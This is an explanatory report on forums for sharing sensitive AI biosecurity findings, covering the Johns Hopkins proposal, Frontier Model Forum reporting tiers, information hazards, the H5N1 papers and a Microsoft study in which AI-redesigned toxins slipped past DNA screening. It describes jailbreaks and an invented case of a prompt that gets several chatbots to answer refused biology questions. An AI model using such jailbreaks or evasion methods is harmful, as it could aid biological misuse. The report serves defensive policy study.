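# Public-private forums for sharing sensitive AI risk information and red-teaming results

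## What a sharing forum is and why it was proposed

A sharing forum is a standing arrangement in which AI companies, government agencies and outside experts exchange sensitive information about AI risks under agreed rules. They might share the result of a safety test, a newly found way round a model's safeguards, or a warning that a hostile group has taken an interest in a particular pathogen. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a biosecurity research centre in Baltimore, made an early proposal for such a forum because the relevant knowledge is split between the companies that build AI models, which know what the models can do, and governments and life scientists, who know which biological threats are real.

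If a chatbot gives a tester instructions for spreading a disease, a software engineer at the company cannot tell whether the instructions would work. Hanke, Hopkins and Cicero (2024) pointed out in *Response to DOE RFI on the Frontiers in AI for Science, Security* that non-experts struggle to judge such an answer because much of the relevant information is classified. An official with the right clearance could check it, but cannot see what an unreleased model does until the company shows it to somebody in government.

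Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all expanding their biological testing in September 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), though experts saw limits to what the companies could do to prepare for misuse. A company cannot simply make its models refuse all biology questions. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of its models, told the newspaper that the information behind a bioweapon also goes into an antidote or a vaccine. Someone therefore has to decide which biology questions models should answer, and it is unclear who knows enough to do so.

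### Terms and organisations

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model fail or do harm, in order to find weaknesses before others do. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI* (2024) distinguishes two kinds. A red team may try to break the model's safeguards, for instance with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer what its developers trained it to refuse. Or it may try to elicit a dangerous ability, to see whether the model has it. A working jailbreak shows the company a flaw it can patch, whereas eliciting a dangerous ability shows what the model can do and may also produce hazardous biological information.

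A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. Red-teaming is one form, and Hanke and colleagues list others: automated benchmarks, which give a model a fixed set of tasks and score the results by machine; controlled trials with human volunteers; and tests of whether a model can do something nobody could do before.

The controlled trials measure uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's performance on a harmful task over what they could do without it. The usual yardstick is the internet. A research team led by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, in a passage quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, asked whether language models "enable humans to perform better than with internet-only resources". If 20 people in 100 finish a task with the internet alone, and 35 in 100 finish it with the model as well, the uplift is 15 percentage points. (Those numbers are invented.)

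A biological AI model analyses, predicts or generates biological sequences, structures or functions. Steph Guerra of the research organisation RAND, who previously built up the US government's capacity to evaluate models, contrasted these tools with chatbots in *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) because they produce DNA and RNA sequences instead of text. A chatbot mostly spreads existing knowledge, so it makes sense to measure uplift. A biological model could produce new knowledge, and could therefore raise the worst harm anyone can do. For that reason, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security argued that uplift trials do not suit biological models in isolation, though it did want tests of how much a chatbot helps people to operate one.

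A "capability of concern" is a model ability that could contribute to large-scale harm, but people differ on how much the term covers. The examples in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, offensive cyberattack, and models that act autonomously. The Johns Hopkins definition focuses on pandemics, with examples such as designing virus subtypes that evade immunity. A sharing forum that used this definition would invite different people from one that used the Frontier Model Forum's.

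Four organisations need an introduction:

- The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a non-profit through which large AI developers share safety and security information. Its members in May 2026 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models, the most capable of their day, for the British government.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is its American counterpart, a division of the Commerce Department. Until June 2025 it was the US AI Safety Institute. By November 2026 it had yet another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.
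- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the US agency that handles cyber defence. It shares its initials with a law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which is a separate thing.

### The Johns Hopkins proposal

On 29 November 2023 the Center brought 51 people to a Washington hotel for five hours. Six AI companies sent staff: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Officials came from the White House and from the departments of Energy, Commerce, Defense, State and Homeland Security, and a group from the UK Cabinet Office joined remotely. The rest came mostly from universities and research groups. Nobody was allowed to attribute remarks to a speaker afterwards.

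The meeting's agenda covered what legal requirements the United States needed beyond President Biden's executive order on AI and how to hold developers accountable. It listed no session on information sharing. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposed the forum in its write-up, *Advancing Governance Models for Frontier for AIxBio* (2023), as part of one of four takeaways. The Center called on the executive branch to set up real-time exchange among developers, deployers (the firms that put models into products) and biosecurity experts outside government. It also wanted "the US government and/or civil society" to create a lasting forum for sensitive risk information, including red-teaming results. The other takeaways concerned which risks to prioritize, mandatory safety measures and a liability law, so the Center clearly meant the forum to accompany regulation, not replace it.

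It is unclear how much support the idea had at the meeting. In 2024 the Center called real-time exchange one of the meeting's key findings, but the write-up states that its takeaways are the Center's own views and not a consensus. In its announcement, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023) described a dialogue meant for sharing perspectives. The Center reported only that the companies were ready to work with the government and wanted it to clarify which risks to prioritize and how to evaluate whether their models posed them. A company could badly want that guidance and still prefer not to show its red-teaming results to its competitors.

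The Department of Energy sought public comment on a plan to build very powerful AI models for science in its *Request for Information on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology* (2024). Hanke and colleagues included the forum proposal in the Center's response on 11 November 2024. On 3 December, the Center sent much the same passage to the US AI Safety Institute, which had asked about the safety of chemical and biological models.

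The December version asked the institute to work with the Energy Department on a forum with these parts:

- recurring meetings between industry and government, with biosafety and biosecurity experts from universities, non-profits and companies there to educate both;
- security clearances for designated staff at AI companies;
- regular communication about priorities, testing standards and known risks, possibly with classified briefings;
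- mechanisms copied or adapted from CISA the agency, so that information, including classified information, could move;
- hosting and funding by the government.

The briefings depend on the clearances, since an official may not pass classified intelligence to an engineer without a clearance. For the CISA mechanisms, the Center cited guidance on how the federal government shares cyber threat information with those outside it, which is the direction of sharing the companies had asked for. The Center named the Bioeconomy Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) as an overall model. ISACs are membership bodies through which organisations exchange security warnings, but the government would run and pay for the new one.

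The proposal changed in two ways between 2023 and December 2024. The government was now to be the host, whereas the earlier phrase "and/or civil society" had left that open. The focus also changed. The 2023 meeting dealt mainly with large language models and touched only briefly on biological design tools, while the December request was about biological AI models. The developers of biological models are harder to bring together. A handful of large companies build the leading language models, but the Center counted hundreds of biological models or more, many of them from university groups with little money and little awareness of biosecurity. The Center also did not settle who would admit members, who would decide what is shared, or what would happen after a leak.

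Others have since proposed related bodies. Hersman (2026) argued for an "AI Threat Fusion Center" in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, after the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos models caused alarm.

### Sharing, reporting and response

Proposals of this kind run into trouble early if people confuse a sharing forum with a place to report accidents. The Frontier Model Forum published its issue brief on 12 May 2026 to separate three activities that people tend to lump together:

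| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a fixed period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among all the parties | Usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing the damage and putting it right |

A developer is sharing when it briefs an agency on early red-teaming results before anything has gone wrong. It is reporting when someone has used the model in an attack and it gives the notice that the law requires within a set number of days. Its engineers are doing incident response when they shut down the attacker's accounts. Reporting is usually required by law, while sharing is generally voluntary and depends on trust. The FMF considers near misses and odd signals that fall short of a reportable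 incident to be material for sharing.

The distinction matters in practice because, the FMF warned, companies will "rationally limit what they share" if attending a forum can trigger a duty to report. The FMF has an interest in this conclusion, since its members are the companies that would carry those duties, but the incentive it describes is real. A company lawyer who knows that a remark will start a regulator's reporting deadline will advise silence. In slides for a US government workshop two days later, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) added that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. In its 2023 write-up, the Johns Hopkins Center called for both the forum and mandatory "no-fault" incident reporting, which would not assign blame.

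### The argument in four premises

Nobody at the Center numbered the steps, but the case for a forum comes apart into four claims, and it needs all of them:

1. Knowledge is divided. Developers understand the models; governments and life scientists understand the threats.
2. Neither part suffices alone to judge the risk or reduce it.
3. One-to-one contacts, between a company and an agency or a company and an expert, leave gaps.
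4. The gain from sharing exceeds the harm from leaks.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asserted the division of knowledge between companies and governments in 2023 and repeated it almost word for word in both 2024 responses. Its later policy summary (2025) added that no government guidance told companies which risks threatened national security and most needed evaluation. A direct test would compare the risks companies test for with the risks that worry officials with security clearances. If the two lists largely agree, the division is small. The evidence would also have to be recent, because the division may have narrowed since 2023. The Center expected developers to hire biologists and governments to hire AI specialists, and by autumn 2026 Britain had an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic,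 as the Hindustan Times reported.

Divided knowledge might also be harmless. A bank can lock its safe without knowing which gang is planning a robbery, and an AI company could put strict safeguards on all pathogen work without any intelligence briefings, if it were willing to turn away some vaccine researchers. Cases in which one side's knowledge changed the other's assessment of a model would be evidence that neither side suffices alone. For example, a virologist might find that an answer the company had dismissed would actually work, or the company's engineers might show that an alarming score came from a badly built test. An experiment would provide better evidence. Company staff, outside experts and a mixed panel would each judge the same model outputs, to see whether the mixed panel is more accurate than the better of the other two groups.

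Companies and governments already have one-to-one contacts. An executive order of June 2026 asked companies to give the US government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. But the testing framework is confidential, and neither side has to publish the results or even say that a review took place, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. An agency can therefore learn of a weakness in one company's model while a rival whose model has the same weakness learns nothing. Ten organisations that deal with one another in pairs need 45 separate relationships, while a forum needs only ten memberships, although a single agency that talks to everyone could also pass the findings on. The premise that one-to-one contacts are not enough needs evidence of findings that failed to spread, such as two companies discovering the same flaw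 months apart, or a government warning reaching one developer and missing the others. Such failures are hard to find because private channels hide them. The gap may be clearer among developers of biological models. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security reported in 2024 that these developers had hardly cooperated on safety and were largely absent from the task force on chemical and biological misuse in the US institute's consortium.

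That leaves the leaks. Some true information is dangerous merely because it spreads (the usual term is an information hazard), and the Center warned that details of biological evaluations could serve as "misuse roadmaps". Whether to tell one more person comes down to a comparison. Let *q* be the chance that the new recipient prevents some harm with the information, and *B* the size of that harm; let *p* be the chance that the information leaks through that recipient, and *L* the harm the leak would do. Telling them is worthwhile if

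*q* × *B* > *p* × *L*.

The risk of a leak also grows with the number of recipients. If each of *n* recipients leaks independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. As an illustration, if *p* is 1 per cent, the chance is about 6 per cent with six recipients and about 40 per cent with 51, the size of the 2023 meeting. The benefit need not grow in the same way, because once the few people who can fix a problem know about it, telling more people may add little. Supporting the premise would therefore require a record of leaks from comparable forums, a record of what members changed because of something they heard there, and an estimate of *L*. For a finding that bears on a pandemic, *L* could be enormous and is very hard to estimate, so a modest change in the guess at *p* can reverse the answer.

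## What would be shared, and why biological findings are harder to share

Members of a sharing forum might exchange six kinds of information, and the harm from a leak would depend on which kind leaked. The people who hold each kind are often not the ones who can act on it.

| Kind of information | Who holds it | Who needs it | What a leak would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard weaknesses, such as jailbreaks | The tester or company that found them | Every developer whose model has the same weakness | Misuse until developers fix the weakness, or indefinitely if anyone can download the model |
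| Threat actors and patterns of misuse | Company staff who investigate suspicious accounts; intelligence and police services | Other developers, whose models the same people may try next | Suspects learn that someone is watching and change their methods; innocent users lose their privacy |
| Evaluation results | The developer, outside testers, government institutes | Officials judging the risk; rivals with models of similar ability | Hostile groups learn which model to use, and for what |
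| Test methods | Developers, specialist contractors, government institutes | Anyone who has to run a test or check one | The questions and answers may teach hazardous biology, and a developer could train a model to pass |
| Mitigations | Developers and makers of security software | Developers with few safety staff, such as university groups | Attackers learn what they have to get round |
| Government threat priorities | Intelligence agencies and officials with clearances | Developers deciding what to test and block | Adversaries learn what officials fear, and perhaps how they found out |

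The large AI companies already share some of this information with each other under an agreement that covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*.

Sharing test methods or mitigations carries some risk, even though they seem the safest things on the list to share. Suppose a developer tests whether a biological model can predict which virus variants would evade existing vaccines. A good score means the model could help people design better vaccines. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pointed out that someone with malicious aims could use the same test to see how well the model would serve them.

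Details of a mitigation can also reveal sensitive information. The developers of ESM3, a model that works with proteins, compared a version trained without certain worrying viral sequences with one trained with them. The Center reported that leaving the data out could make the model worse at a task involving viral proteins without unduly harming its work on other proteins. Another developer could copy that safeguard, but anyone who wanted to undo it would also have a good idea of where to start.

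### Three test cases

Three invented disclosures make the differences easier to see:

- *The shared jailbreak.* A tester at one company finds a prompt that gets its chatbot to answer biology questions it should refuse. She tries the prompt on three rival companies' chatbots and it works on all of them.
- *The capability finding.* A company runs a controlled trial on a model it has not yet released. Volunteers who have the model do far better at one step of pathogen work than volunteers who have only the internet.
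- *The government warning.* Intelligence officers learn what a hostile group is attempting. Officials then draw up a notice of the biology tasks that worry them most, and want developers to test for those tasks and block them.

The rival companies could probably block the shared jailbreak within days of seeing the prompt. The capability finding gives the company no bug to fix, since the model is simply good at biology. The company has to decide whether to release the model and with what restrictions. It may need a virologist to judge whether this step stops most would-be attackers or is something any competent graduate student can already do. The government warning goes from officials to companies, and the engineers who could act on it may lack the clearance to read the intelligence behind it.

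### Information hazards

The three cases are also dangerous in different ways. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help somebody cause it. He sorted these hazards into types, three of which closely fit the cases.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The wording of the shared jailbreak is a small data hazard, because anyone who has the prompt can paste it into a model.

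An idea hazard is a general idea that can cause harm even without details. Bostrom observed that merely showing something is possible can make others more likely to succeed in repeating it. The capability finding is mostly a hazard of this type. If a hostile group hears that a model helps a great deal with a certain step, it learns where to focus its effort, even without seeing a transcript.

An attention hazard can arise even when all the information is already public. There are countless ways to do harm, and a list of the most promising ones shortens an attacker's search. Bostrom noted that the better defenders get at identifying their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy. The government warning is such a conclusion, so its list of tasks would be useful to an attacker even if every task on it appeared in a textbook.

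Redaction therefore works much better on some disclosures than on others. A company can announce that it has found a jailbreak without revealing the wording. Withholding details does not remove an idea hazard, because the general idea is itself hazardous, and a document's title alone may be enough to create an attention hazard.

Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt will infer that the idea is valuable. If a company publishes detailed biology results for five models and then says almost nothing about the sixth, attentive readers will suspect that the sixth model's results were alarming. A forum could reduce this problem by handling reassuring and alarming results in the same way, so that readers can't infer anything from confidentiality alone.

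Bostrom catalogued these harms without trying to establish how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of openness, so calling something an information hazard does not settle whether to share it. His catalogue also includes the loss a firm suffers when a competitor learns its secrets. An AI company has reason to fear both this loss and harm to the public, and when it declines to share a test result, outsiders often can't tell which it is worried about.

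### Why the rules for software flaws transfer badly

Security researchers have an established routine for sharing dangerous information. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, allows a fixed period for repairs, often 90 days, and then publishes the details. By then most users should have installed the patch, so the details help other defenders more than they help attackers. The deadline also puts pressure on slow makers.

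Biology has no equivalent of a quick software patch. Nobody can withdraw a published method from the people who have read it, and immunizing people against a new threat takes time. Vaccines usually take years. COVID-19 vaccines were exceptionally quick, but the first approvals still came about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, and countries then had to manufacture and deliver billions of doses.

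A rough formula shows what the delay does to *L*, the harm from a leak. Let *h* be the expected harm for each day on which attackers have the information and defenders have no answer to it, and let *T* be the number of such days. Then

*L* ≈ *h* × *T*.

If a software patch takes two weeks and a vaccine takes eleven months, *T* is about 24 times as large for the vaccine, and *h* may be larger too. The 90-day deadline also stops making sense for pathogens. Publishing on day 91 punishes a negligent software company, but with a pathogen it would mostly harm the public.

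AI models fall in between. When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can change the filters for every user on the same day, so a shared jailbreak is close to an ordinary software flaw. If people have already downloaded the model, the company cannot force them to fix their copies. Removing a capability is harder than blocking a jailbreak. The company can withhold the model, refuse whole categories of question or train a new version without some of the data, but each of these options takes something useful away from legitimate researchers.

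Companies that make DNA to order run programs that check each requested sequence for signs of danger. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi's *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* describes two ways that flaws in these programs differ from typical software flaws. The flaws researchers most often study tend to appear in several competing tools, and they come from changes in biological understanding or badly kept public databases more than from one programmer's mistake. So telling a single maker is not enough, and the first maker to announce a repair could expose the rest. A jailbreak that works on several companies' AI models presents the same problem. The paper also describes a consortium that maintains a common definition of dangerous sequences. The consortium has written data-sharing agreements for such disclosures and is trying to set up a permanent working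 group.

### The H5N1 papers

The best-known attempt to publish a biological finding with the dangerous parts removed ended in full publication. In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people, so the experiments suggested that a very deadly virus could become contagious.

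Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on research that people could misuse, asked the authors and journals to publish the general conclusions but omit the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board could not compel them to do so. Officials said they would look for a way to share the omitted details with scientists and health authorities who had a legitimate need.

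That second part never worked, because the people with a legitimate need were spread across the world, many of them in countries where H5N1 was circulating in poultry. Someone would have had to decide who qualified, persuade governments to accept the decisions and keep the details from spreading further. In February 2012 the World Health Organization convened experts in Geneva, who preferred to wait and publish the papers in full. In March the US board considered revised versions and recommended full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government also made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send his revised manuscript abroad. Both papers were published with their methods by the end of June.

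Redaction had also started too late. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011, and reviewers and colleagues had seen the manuscripts. Once newspapers had reported that such a virus was possible, redacting the papers could not contain the idea hazard, and months of argument added an attention hazard. Nobody is publicly known to have used the papers to cause harm. That is mildly reassuring, but it would very probably be true even if the papers had created a small yearly chance of a catastrophe.

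A company with the capability finding would be in much the same position as the board. The result would be too useful to withhold from everyone, but there would be no agreed list of people who should see it. A sharing forum could at least draw up that list before anyone needed it.

### A screening flaw handled in confidence

Researchers faced a similar dilemma in 2023, but had better tools for dealing with it. That October, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft, working only on computers, found that freely available AI programs could redesign a known toxin so that DNA companies' screening software failed to recognise it. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) published the expanded study in *Science* as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*.

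Horvitz and Wittmann first approached two large DNA manufacturers, whose software missed thousands of the altered sequences. They then passed their paper quietly to a few trusted contacts, including some in government. Horvitz recalled on a Microsoft Research podcast that a White House biosecurity official called it the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity. In software security, a zero day is a flaw that defenders do not yet know about.

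Jacob Beal, who worked for a maker of screening software, asked whom the team could safely tell, a question every forum will face. Microsoft Research's *The Paraphrase Project* gives the team's answer, which was that anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to include. Telling such a person adds almost nothing to *p* × *L* in the earlier comparison with *q* × *B*, because they could have found the flaw without help.

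The team modelled itself on the emergency response teams that handle serious software flaws. Wittmann said the major screening tools had a patch within a week or two. That patch dealt with a single toxin, so the team then tested the tools against altered versions of 72 proteins. In about July 2024, the team told the members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group of more than 40 companies and organisations in ten countries, about the flaw and where to get the updated software. Horvitz wrote in Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* that the team worked confidentially with partners for ten months and waited to go public until the patches were in wide use.

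Before the repair, detection varied a great deal between tools. Some flagged hardly any of the altered proteins that computer predictions rated most likely to keep working. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a December 2024 preprint by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports that after the repair the tools flagged an average of 97 per cent of that group. The improvement was large, but the figure leaves out the variants rated less likely to work, and the predictions might be wrong. The average could also hide one weak tool.

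Deciding what to publish took far longer than the repair, between a year and a half and nearly two years by Wittmann's account. Some experts the team consulted urged full openness so that other people could build defences, while others wanted as little as possible in print. The reviewers for *Science* then asked for some of the details the team had held back. For each detail, the team asked what it would let a malicious person do that they could not do already. This let the team put a good deal back, and the *Science* paper contains more than the preprint.

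They left the rest with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit that decides who may have it. Tessa Alexanian, its technical lead, described three tiers of increasing sensitivity:

- the altered protein sequences;
- the sequences together with a record of whether the screening tools caught them;
- the computer code that produced the results.

An applicant tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement with confidentiality terms. Alexanian said most people with a recognisable institution and a sensible reason should get access, and that IBBIS would tell rejected applicants why and let them reply. The rules allow IBBIS to declassify material once the risk falls and to hand the collection to another organisation if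 IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the system running.

This is close to what the US government failed to arrange in 2012. But the newer case was easier because the defence that needed repairing was software. A flaw in a vaccine could not have been fixed in two weeks, and the finding would have had to stay confidential for years. The software repair will also become outdated. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, one of the two manufacturers, wanted somebody to repeat the study every six months, since its AI tools were already two years old when the paper appeared. Alexanian was still calling the access system a pilot, and it is not yet clear whether it can keep the wrong people out or let enough of the right ones in.

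### The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers

The Microsoft team had to invent its tiers for one study. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* is an attempt to set general rules in advance for reporting what AI companies test. It came out on 18 March 2025, according to the Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream*, and reflects preliminary thinking among the member companies. Its underlying rule is that information should go to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that spreading it will not create a hazard.

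| Tier | Who may see it | What it normally covers |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | The research question, the area of biology, the general method, the participants' expertise, the model's name, harmless sample tasks, how the results were calculated, the main findings and the study's limitations |
| Trusted networks | Relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key vendors and third-party facilitators | Full threat models (who might do harm, and by what route), detailed test methods, detailed interpretation of results, and an outline of how testers boosted the model's abilities |
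| Private | People who need the information to protect the model or make a decision about it, such as the developer, the evaluator or a national security agency | Specific exploitable weaknesses, training data and private test datasets |

Suppose a company runs an uplift trial in virology. Under these rules it could tell the public that it ran a controlled trial, how much biology the volunteers knew, how they scored with and without the model, and what overall risk level it assigned. Other developers and trusted researchers could also see the detailed design and what the company thought the scores meant. If the trial exposed a specific way to extract dangerous answers from the model, only those responsible for the model or its security would learn the method.

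Eight of the eighteen categories can change tier depending on the results. For instance, a company would usually name the model it tested, but not if the results revealed a weakness that could significantly raise biological risk. The Frontier Model Forum still favours naming a model that is already public, so that outside security experts can help fix it. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, however, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested an openly available model that seldom refused dangerous questions, and withheld its name as an information hazard. Withholding the name seems the better choice for models that people can download, since outside experts cannot repair copies already on other people's computers.

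The same difficulty affects the rule for sharing details of a weakness more widely. The Frontier Model Forum would allow this after the weakness is fixed, or after a set time such as 12 months. A time limit suits a jailbreak in a model that the company controls, but a year may pass without reducing the risk from a downloadable model or a biological finding.

Experts disagreed about how much a company should say about boosting a model's abilities before a test, for example by giving it extra tools or training. Many wanted those details published. A low score means little if the testers made little effort to boost the model's abilities. The Frontier Model Forum found too little agreement and put an outline of the methods in the middle tier, but suggested that a company might publish the number of hours its testers spent.

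The tiers have a more basic weakness. Some experts told the Frontier Model Forum that a company claiming its model lacks a dangerous ability should publish more than usual, so that others can check the claim. A company whose model has crossed a danger threshold may publish little beyond the overall risk level. Each rule is sensible on its own, but together they give the public the least evidence about the models that are dangerous. Anyone who knows the rules, including attackers, can also take a terse report as a sign that a model may be dangerous.

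Companies keep information private to protect proprietary interests as well as to prevent misuse. The Frontier Model Forum cites both concerns when it places training data in the private tier. Companies also differ in what they tell the public. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three unusually detailed reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each contained useful details that the other two left out. If one company can safely publish a detail about its tests, its rivals need a specific reason for treating the equivalent detail as dangerous.

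The tiers are workable for the shared jailbreak. The wording goes privately to the affected developers, and the wider trusted network may be told that a weakness exists, but not the method or which models have it. For the capability finding, the public might learn only the risk level, and trusted experts could see the analysis unless the threat was so severe that the company kept most of it private. The company might then exclude the outside virologist whose judgement it needs. The tiers do not cover the government warning, because they govern what companies disclose about their own tests. Officials would need separate rules for deciding which developers should see it.

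## Forms a forum can take, and how earlier ones performed

Reporting tiers determine who may see a finding, but someone still has to receive the report, check it and send it on. The four main ways to organise that work differ most in who reads reports that still name the sender.

| Form | Who runs it | How a report travels | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member-run ISAC | The organisations that belong to it | A member warns the centre. Analysts check the warning, remove the member's name if asked, and alert the other members | Financial Services ISAC |
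| Government-run exchange | A government agency | A participant sends data in a fixed format. The agency's computers copy it to everyone who has signed up | Automated Indicator Sharing |
| Clearinghouse | A central office, usually in government | Anyone who finds a problem tells the office. Its staff judge how serious it is and tell only those who can act | FinCEN, the US Treasury office that collects banks' reports of suspicious payments |
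| Independent third party | A body with no power to punish the sender | The sender gives a full account. The body removes the identities and shares what is left | Aviation Safety Reporting System |

### Member-run centres

ISACs began with Presidential Decision Directive 63, which Bill Clinton signed in May 1998. Private companies owned most of the country's banks, power lines and telephone networks, so the government often could not tell when hackers attacked them. The directive encouraged the owners to set up a centre that would collect reports of attacks, remove identifying details and pass the rest to industry and government. It left the design to the companies, though it suggested copying some features of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. The directive described a single centre, but industries built their own, starting with the Financial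 Services ISAC in 1999.

That centre is a non-profit funded by its members. If a bank finds new malware attached to a fake invoice, its security staff can send the centre the file's digital fingerprint and the sender's address, with or without the bank's name. Analysts compare the report with others and issue an alert, so other banks can block the address the same day. Each alert is marked with how far recipients may share it, from red (nobody beyond the people who received it) through amber and green to clear (anyone).

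This works well because the banks face the same attackers, the sender gives up little by sharing the warning, and each recipient can act on it without the others. The same is true of the shared jailbreak, but the capability finding is different because it reveals something valuable about an unreleased product and the recipients may have nothing to block.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security named the Bioeconomy ISAC as a model for its forum, but the ISAC has a different purpose. It helps laboratories and drug manufacturers defend their computers and equipment against hackers. People from biotechnology and cybersecurity founded it as a non-profit in 2021, with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory as a partner. Its best-known publication is a November 2021 alert about Tardigrade, malware found at biomanufacturing sites, though outside analysts soon disputed how novel the malware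 was. Members who know how to secure a networked fermenter may not be able to judge whether a chatbot's advice on virology is correct.

The benefits of ISACs are hard to measure because members keep their exchanges confidential and attacks that failed because of a warning are hard to count. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's own centre, conceded that people saw ISACs as ineffective "not too long ago". Its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* cites as evidence of success that officials now want to form an ISAC whenever they see a gap in information sharing, which is a good sign that ISACs are popular but a much weaker one that they stop attacks.

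### A government exchange: Automated Indicator Sharing

Better data exist for the government-run exchange, and they are discouraging. The agency CISA created Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2016 to meet its duties under the 2015 Act. The programme is free and voluntary. It lets participants' computers exchange, in real time, technical signs of an attack ("indicators"), such as the address of a hacker's server, and defensive measures against them.

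The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, reviews the programme every two years. The yearly totals in DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) show a sharp rise and an even sharper fall:

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
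| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The volume of data shared through AIS fell by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022. In a 2024 review, the inspector general attributed the loss of participants partly to CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting organisations that could supply data. The agency stopped promoting AIS in May 2022 and did not explain why, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. At least one major organisation learned that AIS existed only by doing its own research.

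Most of the lost volume came from a single federal agency. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, reported that the agency's contribution fell from about 9 million indicators in 2021 to 16,697 in 2022, after responsibility passed from one government body to another. The inspector general attributed the drop to unspecified security concerns about moving information into AIS. If that is right, a government agency did not trust a government exchange with its data, which should worry anyone planning to share red-teaming results through one.

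The recovery in 2024 also depended on one contributor, a private cybersecurity platform that joined in March. By the end of the year, it had supplied 89 per cent of the indicators in the collection open to all participants. DHS OIG warned that the programme was relying too much on a few partners. The number of participants remained 65 per cent below its peak.

SANS objected that the 2024 review had measured throughput, when the important question was whether the programme prevented any attacks. The criticism is fair, because one good warning is more useful than a million stale addresses. But the other evidence on AIS is thin or unflattering. DHS OIG (2022) had already found limited progress on the quality of the information, and Security Magazine reported a similar complaint that fixed data fields favoured speed and volume over the context defenders need. For the 2025 report, investigators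 asked 135 participants for their views, and ten replied, none of them federal agencies. The outside participants they interviewed called AIS useful. AIS cost about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of the 105 participants.

CISA also has a security clearance programme that is relevant to the government warning. In 2024 it maintained 1,991 active clearances for people in the private sector, 396 of them granted that year. Clearing engineers at AI companies would therefore extend an existing practice.

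### Aviation's independent third parties

In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport, outside Washington, flew into a mountain after the pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA (2021), the crew told their company, but there was no mechanism for sharing the warning with other airlines.

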